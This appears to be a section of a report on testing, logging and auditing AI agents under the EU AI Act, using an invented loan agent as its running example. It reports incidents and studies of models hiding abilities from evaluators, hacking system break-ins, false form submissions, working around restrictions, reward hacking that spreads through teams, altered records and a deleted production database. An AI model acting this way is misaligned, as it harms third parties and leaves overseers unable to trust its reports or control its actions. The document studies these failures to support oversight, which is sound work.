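OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one study in which models that often reason about how a test will grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One might expect the opposite from models that recognise a test. OpenAI thinks the difference may depend partly on what a model believes the test is measuring. For example, a model that thinks its skill is being tested might treat a warning as part of the puzzle. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results were useful for comparing models, even though the rates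 in tests did not match those in real use.

Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could hide its abilities during an assessment to get less monitoring later. Anthropic also thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can currently detect.

Mistaking a real system for a simulated one is just as serious as the reverse. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its search, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and Claude broke into other organisations' systems. A limit such as "does not attack real systems" works only if the model can tell which systems are real.

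More realistic tests help, but observing the agent in use is also necessary. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for new failures. The lender could regularly check the addresses on the loan agent's outgoing email and publish the result beside the test result. If the two differ, an applicant should care about the result from real use.

### What developers disclose

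*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, eight of them on safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 fields in those areas had no public information.

| What the Index found | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Refers to a safety framework | 15 |
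| Reports results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Has a system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documents third-party testing | 3 |
| Has no public information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
| Documents no guardrails | 9 |

Half the products refer to a safety framework, which describes how a company intends to manage risk. But a deployer that wants to know how often an agent breaks a particular limit needs test results, which only a few products provide.

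The products also differed widely. Only Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the products from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one. For platforms on which businesses build their own agents, 66% of the safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. The developer of such a platform doesn't know what each customer will connect to its agent, and the customer can't inspect the model. If a lender builds an agent this way, the lender may be the only one able to test the finished product.

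Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the products. An empty field therefore means they found no public information, and the company may have done tests it didn't publish. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Documentation of AI models is also selective. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared 26 ethical guidelines with ten model cards, which are short descriptions that developers publish with their models. All ten cards described the quality of the model's data, training or evaluation. They rarely explained measures for security, safety and privacy, although the guidelines often called for such explanations.

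The large developers' system cards come closest to a disclosure of behavioural limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, meaning tests of whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6.2 cover several limits that matter for agents:

- whether the agent gets around an explicit refusal or attacks systems outside its task
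- whether it hides obstacles that kept it from finishing
- whether it takes destructive actions, exposes sensitive data or exceeds its permissions
- whether it carries out unauthorised requests from other agents

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, shows that the figures in a card depend heavily on the conditions under which they are measured. In one set of coding tests, the model behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, against 40% to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In these tests, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's output themselves, a technique called "prefill". Anthropic's monitoring, by contrast, found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output of the model, and a long run may contain 200 of them. If violations were independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion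 would affect up to 2% of such runs.

Both figures are correct, but a deployer that quoted only one would mislead its readers. The prefill tests show how the model behaves after a bad start, while the monitoring figure covers ordinary use, including much work in which no restriction hindered the model. Neither figure covers the lender's own combination of instructions and tools.

A card can also report a rate only for failures that someone thought to test. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but a follow-up describes other failures, such as agents altering records or hiding a change to code. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports Anthropic's argument that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as an exchange develops. An agent's card should therefore state how long the test runs were.

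### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. These cases can serve as a test of stated limits. The report groups them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

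The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page did not describe any suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

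The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A test that checked each item could have found no violation, although a false murder tip is arguably destructive because it could waste investigators' time. Whoever wrote the list was evidently thinking of other harms.

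In another evaluation, the instructions did cover the action. They told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. These limits failed because the models misjudged what a click would do or because something else had broken.

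Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. The invented loan agent did something similar when it carried on with two bank statements. Tests of a limit should therefore include tasks that the agent cannot complete without breaking that limit.

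The two failures with forms need different remedies. A limit on effects, such as "the agent sends nothing to an outside organisation without a person's approval", would have covered the police tip even though nobody had foreseen it. When an agent misjudges which button is final, software has to block the submission, because better wording doesn't help. Anthropic took the second approach when it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, replacing a limit on behaviour with a restriction on access.

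The case also shows that an observed failure rate depends on who checks for failures and when. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports, from the police statement, that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", had not noticed the tip because their website had marked it as spam. Had Anthropic published a failure rate in August, it would have counted this run as a success. A disclosure should therefore state how the provider checked for violations and how long after the runs it checked.

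### Limits that fail in a group

A limit that holds for an agent working alone may fail once the agent can see what others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could honestly fail the test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass it.

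Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code, where code that passed the visible tests was marked "accepted". In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment traced this increase to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not receive it. A provider that tested the limit without this seemingly harmless sentence would have missed most of the cheating.

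Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat in the record also made other OpenAI models cheat more. The rate for gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests two explanations, which may both be true. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents may also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why so many copied cheats that had not been approved.

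Honest agents could stop the spread if they spoke up early. When a teammate posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw six neighbours' unlabelled code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In those networks, the habit did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It did carry over within a single conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record.

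Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. By the calculation for clean runs, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, or higher if the cases repeated the same problems. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so we can't assume that a company's models all behave alike.

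These experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often a first cheat arises in ordinary work. But *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study that found a similar spread without a planted cheat. In that study, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems under instructions not to cheat. One agent found a weakness in the proof-checking software, and others learned the trick because accepted proofs went into a shared library. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the cheating began within an hour. Some agents checked suspicious proofs, warned others and filed complaints, but according to Vaid they lacked the tools to stop the spread.

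Violations in different runs may therefore not be independent either. If the agents share a record, one violation can cause many more, so 300 clean runs by agents working alone do not limit how high the rate could be in a group. Suppose the invented lender runs several agents that can read one another's closed cases, and one of them has written to an employer and then closed the case successfully. The lender's disclosure covers only agents working alone with no memory of earlier cases. To extend it to the group, the lender would have to repeat the 300 runs with agents that can read that closed case, and publish the second failure rate beside the first.

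## Keeping records from which a run can be explained

The lender in the invented loan case can trace the refusal to a missing bank statement only if its systems recorded the failed request during the run. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require logs for credit agents, but it lets the provider decide most of what the logs contain.

### What the Act requires

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. They must also help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market and the deployer monitor its operation.

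The article lists exact log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in camera footage. These must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. For a credit agent, the provider must decide what level of traceability is "appropriate to the intended purpose".

Article 19, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to keep logs, and Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services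 law keep the logs with the documentation that this law requires. Authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the ten years for which Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation. If an agent enters service in January 2028, an authority could still read its design documents in 2037. But unless another law requires a lender to keep logs for longer, it could delete the log of a January 2028 refusal that August, before the applicant thinks of asking about it.

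None of these articles mentions the agent's reasons, the alternatives it rejected, its individual tool calls or the instructions it was following. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that Article 12 also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Logging tool calls arguably follows from Article 12's purpose, since a deployer that sees only final decisions can hardly notice that its agent skips bank statements. The argument is much weaker for reasons and rejected alternatives, because a deployer can often check whether the agent is working properly without them. The Commission plans guidelines on the high-risk requirements, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk.

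### What the draft standards add

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, will give providers more detail. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final-draft stage and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment. The European standard refers to the international one for part of its requirements.

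The May draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is subtitled "Logging" and covers only logging, unlike the working draft that Nannini and colleagues described. Any standard that explains what transparent "operation" means for an agent would therefore have to be a separate one.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. In that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention can each trigger a log entry. The entry for an error should include the error message, its severity and what the system did next, including any retry, fallback or escalation. In the loan case, these details would show that the agent neither repeated the failed request nor told anyone about it.

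The draft may fit the agent's next step less well. The table of contents in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, lists triggers such as software errors, outlying inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their results, but none for a tool call or for delegation to another agent. The failed request would probably count as a software error and the refusal as a result. The averaging in between was neither, so a provider that implemented only the listed triggers might not record it. However, the standard does not prescribe a fixed format, so providers can log more.

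### What an explicable record contains

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which promotes open standards for agents, says a useful record shows what the agent requested, what happened, and which model and policy versions were active. A reader needs several more fields to explain a run.

- **Instruction.** The exact text the agent received shows whether it broke a rule or never had one.
- **Model and policy version.** Both may have changed by the time someone asks. The policy is the deployer's own set of rules, which may differ from what the agent was told.
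- **Tools available at that step.** An agent without a referral tool could not have referred the case.
- **Arguments sent.** These are the inputs to a tool call, such as an email's recipient. Zhao notes that a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, has seven minimum audit fields that include the requested action but not such inputs.
- **Result returned.** The reader needs the result exactly as the agent received it.
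- **Memory read and written.** The entry should show which stored notes the agent used and which it added.
- **Approvals.** The entry should identify the person and exactly what she approved.
- **Errors.** Failed calls belong in the record even if the agent recovered from them.
- **Delegation.** The record should name the person or agent that assigned the task.

Approvals are easy to record badly. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends an attachment to a press address and logs that the user clicked a confirmation in the chat. The firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, but the server's complete log contains no such permission. Someone who saw only the agent's log would have had reason to think the email was properly approved.

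In July 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding such changes. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) uses this incident to show that investigators may be able to establish what an agent did but not who authorised it, which policy applied or how the agent reasoned.

### The failed request, written out

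The table gives a possible record of two steps in the invented loan run. The times and version numbers are also invented.

| Field | Request for the third statement | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the run | Step 2, third of three calls | Step 3 |
| Time | 10:14:07 | 10:14:12 |
| Delegated by | Lender's application system | Lender's application system |
| Instruction | Agent instructions, version 12 | Agent instructions, version 12 |
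| Model and policy | Model version 5, lending rules version 3 | Model version 5, lending rules version 3 |
| Tools available | Credit bureau, bank statements, decision letter, referral to an officer | The same four |
| Arguments or inputs | Applicant's account, third month | 380 and 440 euros |
| Result | No statement | 410 euros |
| Memory | Nothing read or written | Read 380 and 440, wrote 410 |
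| Approval | None requested | None requested |
| Error | Bank's error message, no second request | None |

A reader with version 3 of the lending rules can find both faults. The average uses two inputs, but the rules require three. The next entry is the refusal, which no officer approved, although 410 euros is within the referral band and the agent had a referral tool. The reader could check version 12 of the instructions to see whether the agent had received the referral rule.

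A log of final outputs would contain only the line "Application for 12,000 euros refused", which shows neither fault. Adding the figure of 410 euros would help a reader notice the missed referral, but only if they knew the rule. They still couldn't detect the missing month, because they couldn't tell from the figure whether it came from two statements or three.

Full records take up space. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run produces tens to a few hundred entries, with 64 for a representative database assistant. At 64 entries per run, the lender's 10,000 applications a year would produce 640,000 entries. The lender can save space by storing each version of the instructions, rules and tool list once and putting only the version number in each entry. It then has to keep the old versions for as long as any log refers to them.

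### When another organisation's agent does part of the work

Suppose the lender's agent in the loan case instead asks a data company's agent to collect the statements. The second agent receives two statements and an error, and returns "380, 440" with the status "completed". The lender's log shows a successful delegation, and the error is in the data company's log.

To join the two logs, both companies need a shared identifier. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, adds a short header to each request, with one identifier for the whole run and another for the step that made the request. The receiving system copies both into its own entries, so a reader can place those entries under the right step of the lender's run. *Traccia* (2026) describes a monitoring platform that uses these headers to follow work across networks. The link breaks if any system along the way drops the header. In another of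 Zhao's examples, an email's log entry has no shared identifier and the authorisation server has lost its log for that hour, so nobody can determine whether the email was authorised.

Proving which agent wrote a log entry requires a credential that the other side can check, such as a signed token from an authorisation server. A run identifier isn't enough, since any software can put a name in a log. According to AAIF, a shared method of identification could also let a tool determine which organisation is responsible for the agent. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure still missing. Organisations under common rules can agree on a method, but there is no governing authority to set one for agents that meet on the open internet.

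The order of events can also be hard to establish because each organisation has its own clock. If the bank's clock is three seconds slow, its log may show the lender's request arriving before the lender sent it. Such errors matter when someone has to show that an approval came first. In one of Zhao's examples, the authorisation server logs the approval at 10:02:11 and the mail system logs the delivery at 10:02:15, so a clock error of five seconds would reverse the order. Links between entries are more reliable evidence of order than times. A reply must come after its request, and if an email contains the number of an approved permission, someone must have issued that permission first.

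Even with good identifiers, each organisation controls only its own log. Under Article 25(4) of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with companies that supply its models, tools or services, specifying the information it needs to comply. The agreement could also require the data company to pass on the shared identifier, report partial failures and keep its logs for as long as the lender does. The duty doesn't cover suppliers of free, open-source tools, and it probably doesn't cover the applicant's bank, which only answers requests. The lender should therefore store the bank's error message in full, because the bank may never send anything more.

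### OpenTelemetry and proprietary logs

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It represents a run as a tree of "spans", each a timed operation linked to the one that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets common names for the details recorded in an agent's spans. Each span must include the type of operation and the model's provider. It should also include, when available, the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the requested model and the type of any error.

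By default, OpenTelemetry does not record the instructions, the messages to and from the model, or the list of tools. It warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool lists can be large. With these defaults, the log of the loan run would probably show that a tool call failed. The averaging would appear only as a call to the model, without the figures 380, 440 and 410.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for bugs. An auditor would also need records of authorisation, approvals and policy enforcement, which the conventions do not yet cover. Field names also change between versions. Greptime (2026) lists a new name for the model provider field, so a search for the old name would miss later records. In May 2026, the conventions were still in development, with no public date for a stable version.

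Proprietary formats differ in what they capture. OpenAI's development kit for agents records safety checks and the handing of tasks to other agents as separate spans by default, although a developer can switch recording off. With Anthropic's Claude, tool calls appear in the message history, so an investigator has to reconstruct the steps from the conversation.

Solozobov checked worked examples from six sources, including OpenTelemetry and the Model Context Protocol, for seven kinds of information about a decision. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the agent's reasoning was a gap in all six. The test used only one example per source, written to demonstrate Solozobov's own software, and one person classified the results. It therefore cannot rank the vendors, but it does show that a company shouldn't assume its vendor's standard log is sufficient.

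Evidence recorded in a common format remains readable after the company changes vendors. A deployer can use OpenTelemetry for the order of steps and the shared identifiers, turn on recording for the content it needs, and add its own fields for approvals and policy versions. It will probably need its own fields for memory too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on such records, found that few formats cover tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes to outside systems together.

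### Keeping less personal data

A record detailed enough to explain the loan refusal contains a lot about the applicant's life and may also contain information about other people, such as a joint account holder. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, restricts how long a company may keep it, and sometimes gives people the right to have it erased. The AI Act leaves these rules in force.

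datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for a company's retention schedule. This gives the lender a reason to keep the logs that the Act requires. It does not justify copying whole bank statements into the log, because Article 12 asks for relevant events.

The lender can avoid much of the conflict by choosing what to log. To explain the average, a reader needs the monthly figures and the number of statements. The log can point to the statements in the loan file instead of copying them, so the joint account holder's purchases never enter the log. The lender can then apply one retention period and one set of access rights to the statements in the loan file.

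If content has to be in the log, the lender can encrypt it separately from the structure of the run. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that removes the encrypted content when its retention period ends, keeps the row with the outcome of each decision, and records the removal as a new entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also encrypts content by default and can disclose single events, so a lender could show an applicant or an auditor one step without opening the whole log.

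With these methods, the lender can prove that its agent calculated an average even after the figures 380 and 440 are gone, but not that the agent calculated it correctly. The lender should therefore keep the content for as long as someone can challenge the decision.

A log may also reveal a figure that has been replaced with its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Anyone can hash every whole number from 0 to 10,000 and see which result matches the hash logged for the applicant's income. Combining the figure with a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

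### Why the agent should not be able to edit its log

An agent with access to its own log could change it by accident while tidying up files, or because of a prompt injection. In Anthropic's follow-up to its blackmail tests, agents also altered records. The lender's staff also have a motive to change the log if a refusal leads to a complaint.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The system in *aiAuthZ* computes a hash for each entry from the previous hash, the entry's number and its content:

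hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the content of entry n, and SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes completely if any part of the input changes. If someone altered the entry for the failed request to show a third statement, its hash would no longer match, and correcting that hash would break the link to the next entry. The idea is much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

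Someone with control of the whole log can still rewrite an entry and recompute every hash after it. To make this detectable, the lender has to deposit the latest hash somewhere it cannot change, for instance with an outside time-stamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs its own append-only log.

A perfect chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that it does not guarantee completeness. Zhao therefore recommends comparing the agent's log with an independent record that every relevant action must reach, such as the mail system's delivery log in the email example. The lender could route all requests for bank statements through a separate program that writes its own log. If that program recorded three requests and the agent's log contained two, the lender would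 know that an entry was missing.

A single authentic record of the refusal at 410 euros disproves a lender's claim that every borderline case goes to an officer. To support the claim, the lender needs evidence that its records include every borderline case and that each one went to an officer.

The tools the agent calls and the software that runs it should therefore write the log, using credentials that the agent doesn't have. The agent can still add notes, as long as the log labels them as the model's own account. If the loan agent had noted "three-month average: 410 euros", the tool's entry for the failed request would show that the note was wrong.

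## Reconstructing a run and finding the decisive steps

A good log of the invented loan run contains the failed request as one of perhaps 64 entries. Before the lender can answer a complaint, someone has to turn those entries into a readable account and work out which steps determined the outcome. Reading the log carefully is enough to write the account, but finding the decisive steps usually requires running the agent again with something changed.

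### Turning a trace into an account

The obvious way to get an account of a run is to give a language model the whole trace and ask for a summary. Vineis and colleagues compared this with a method in which the model makes many small judgements and ordinary software checks them.

Their method first rewrites the trace as a uniform list of steps, separating what the agent wrote from what its tools returned. A language model then splits the goal into requirements that someone could verify one at a time. In the invented loan case, "establish three months of disposable income" would become three requirements, one for each month, because the agent can have the statement for one month but not another.

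For each requirement, the method asks three questions at every step:

- Does the agent treat the requirement as settled? The agent's next action decides this.
- Does the trace contain internal evidence for it, meaning something the agent itself wrote, such as a note or the input to a tool?
- Does the trace contain external evidence, such as a tool's result?

The model must cite a specific trace entry for every "yes". Software rejects the answer if that entry doesn't exist or is of the wrong kind. The software then assigns one of eight labels, one for each combination of answers.

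| Treated as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Do behaviour and evidence agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | Yes |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | No |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | No |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | No |
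| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | No |

In the invented loan run, the agent requests the statements at step 2 and averages the figures at step 3. The bank returns 380 and 440 euros for the first two months, and the agent uses both figures, so those months are externally grounded. For the third month, the bank returns only an error, but the agent treats the income as established in its next action, so that month is ungrounded. The label applies to step 2 because the method uses the next action to determine what the agent committed to. If the agent had requested the statement again, the label would have been "genuine gap", meaning that the agent lacked the evidence and acted accordingly.

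The label "self grounded" can mislead. Suppose the agent had written "income received for all three months" before it calculated the average. The missing month could then be labelled "self grounded", which in this scheme means that behaviour and evidence agree. A reader should treat that label as a warning when only the bank can supply the fact.

The officer's missing review would also count as ungrounded, but only if the list of requirements included the lender's referral rule. In the experiments, the model drew up its list from the user's goal alone, and a goal such as "handle this application" does not contain the rule.

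In the last stage, a language model writes the account from the checked report, without access to the raw trace. It may mention only the requirements, actions and observations in the report. For the invented run, the account might read as follows.

> The agent asked the bank for three monthly statements and received two. It then calculated average disposable income as if it had all three, got 410 euros, and sent a refusal based on that figure.

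Vineis and colleagues' account shows where an agent went beyond its evidence. They do not try to judge whether the agent's final answer is correct, and an agent that goes beyond its evidence can still guess correctly.

### How faithful the accounts were

Vineis and colleagues tried the method on 548 traces of agents that answered questions with the help of tools such as web search and a calculator. It produced an account of every trace. The direct summary failed for 99 traces (18.1%), even with up to 20 attempts each. Most of the failures came from long traces. For one type of agent, the failure rate was 34.5% on one set of questions and 1.0% on the other.

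The researchers used a lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on a free plan that limited how much text it could take in at once. Some traces exceeded that limit, which accounts for part of the 18.1%. A model with a higher limit would have summarised more traces, though not necessarily more accurately.

To measure accuracy, a person labelled 32 of the traces by hand, using the same scheme. A report's score was the share of the hand-labelled requirements it reproduced correctly. Reports from the full method averaged 0.816. When the same language model filled in the whole report by itself in one go, its reports averaged 0.061, and 74% of them scored zero.

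The gap is large, but the metric is very strict. A requirement counts as wrong if the report has any discrepancy in its label, its evidence or the change since the previous step, so a score of 0.061 does not mean that 94% of the report's statements are false. The sample is also small, with 32 traces from only 12 questions.

The method itself scored 0.904 and 0.842 on two agents whose traces recorded their tool calls, and 0.644 on a third whose traces consisted mostly of its reasoning. The difference might have other causes, since there were only eight traces from the third agent, but it is what one would expect if tool results are the best evidence of what happened.

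People also rated the written accounts. They rejected 12 of 26 direct summaries as unfaithful to the trace, but none of the 32 accounts from the full method. An automated judge gave 83% of the direct summaries a positive overall rating, while people did so for 22%. A deployer that uses another model to evaluate its explanations may therefore greatly overestimate their quality. The judge did better when it could compare an account with the checked report, and it then caught 14 of the 16 accounts that people had considered unfaithful.

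### Which faults go with failure

An accurate account of a long run may list several faults, some of which may not have affected the outcome. Chaduvula and colleagues looked for kinds of fault that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones.

They began with a classifier that makes single predictions, sorting job advertisements into IT and other work. When they altered the text slightly, feature attribution ranked the most influential words in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. For a small neural network doing the same task, the correlation was 0.61. Feature attribution can therefore be stable for a suitable model, but stability shows only that the method explains a single output consistently.

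Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-5 read agent traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks and mark six kinds of fault, without knowing whether each run had succeeded. Failed and successful runs differed most clearly in state-tracking faults, where the agent's picture of the situation departs from the facts. These faults appeared in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. The invented loan agent made a fault of this kind when it treated two months as three.

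These proportions imply 31 successes and 19 failures, since 6 of 31 is 19.4% and 10 of 19 is 52.6%. Another table in the same paper gives 28 successes and 22 failures. If three of the 31 were failures, the ratio would lie between 2.1 and 5.5, depending on how many of those three runs contained the fault. The association would remain, but the exact figure of 2.7 is unreliable.

An association with failure also does not show that the fault caused it. Invalid tool calls were more common in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor errors that agents could recover from, and that agents may make more of them when attempting something complex. An investigator who found an invalid call in a failed run and didn't check further could easily blame the wrong step.

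On the other benchmark, a set of 33 web tasks, only two runs succeeded. Poor tool choice appeared in 48% of the failures and in neither success, so the researchers called it a "hard blocker". But two runs picked at random from the 33 would both be free of this fault 29% of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance. Both experiments used models from 2025, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and current agents may fail in other ways.

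A provider can use such figures to decide what to look for across thousands of runs, but they can't show whether a state-tracking fault is the reason the invented applicant was refused.

### Asking a model to name the decisive step

*Failure attribution* is the search for the step that went wrong in a particular run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. It often comes before the last action that precedes the harm. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a customer's message contains a prompt injection that demands a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and confirms it. The call that issues the refund only carries out the decision made in the previous step.

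The best-known test is a collection called Who&When. According to *DeFA* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, some assembled by an algorithm and others by hand, with the decisive step marked in each. *Causal Agent Replay* quotes a best score of only about 14% for naming the exact step, although Mahale cautions that this figure is an average over four test conditions.

Scores have since risen but are still low. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that follows the dependencies between steps and compares it with Claude Sonnet 4 working alone. *ReCast* (2026) tested two newer models, prompted to go through each run step by step.

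| Method | Exact step, teams assembled by algorithm | Exact step, teams assembled by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT's best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, step by step | 32.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |

On TraceElephant, a benchmark with fuller traces, the two newer models named the exact step in 16% to 29% of cases. None of these models is among the strongest current ones, but a deployer that simply asks a mid-range model "which step caused this?" should expect a wrong answer most of the time.

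Some answers scored as wrong may be defensible. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that marking the decisive step is often ambiguous and can require expert knowledge. In the invented loan run, one annotator might mark step 3, where the agent averaged two months, while another might mark step 4, where it sent a refusal that should have gone to an officer. A model that chose one annotator's step would score zero against the other's. DeFA therefore also reports how often an answer falls within one or three steps of the marked step.

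Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by planting the error themselves. Who&When Pro has 12,326 labels obtained by replaying the start of a run exactly and then injecting one error, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. This makes the right answer certain, but a real failure may not have a single error to find.

### Replaying a run with one change

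An investigator can change a step and see whether the outcome changes, instead of asking which step looks wrong. In counterfactual replay, the investigator restores the agent and its surroundings to a recorded point, changes one thing and lets the run continue.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test how well models diagnose failures. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds and correct stock records. A second model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement for one action. The software restores the shop to its state before that action, substitutes the new action and lets the original agent finish the task alone.

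An agent may succeed on a second attempt for no better reason than luck. Canale and Soulis therefore also replay the original action from the same point, as a placebo, and subtract:

effect = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

They run each version five times. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the replacement action and one of five with the original, the effect is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points.

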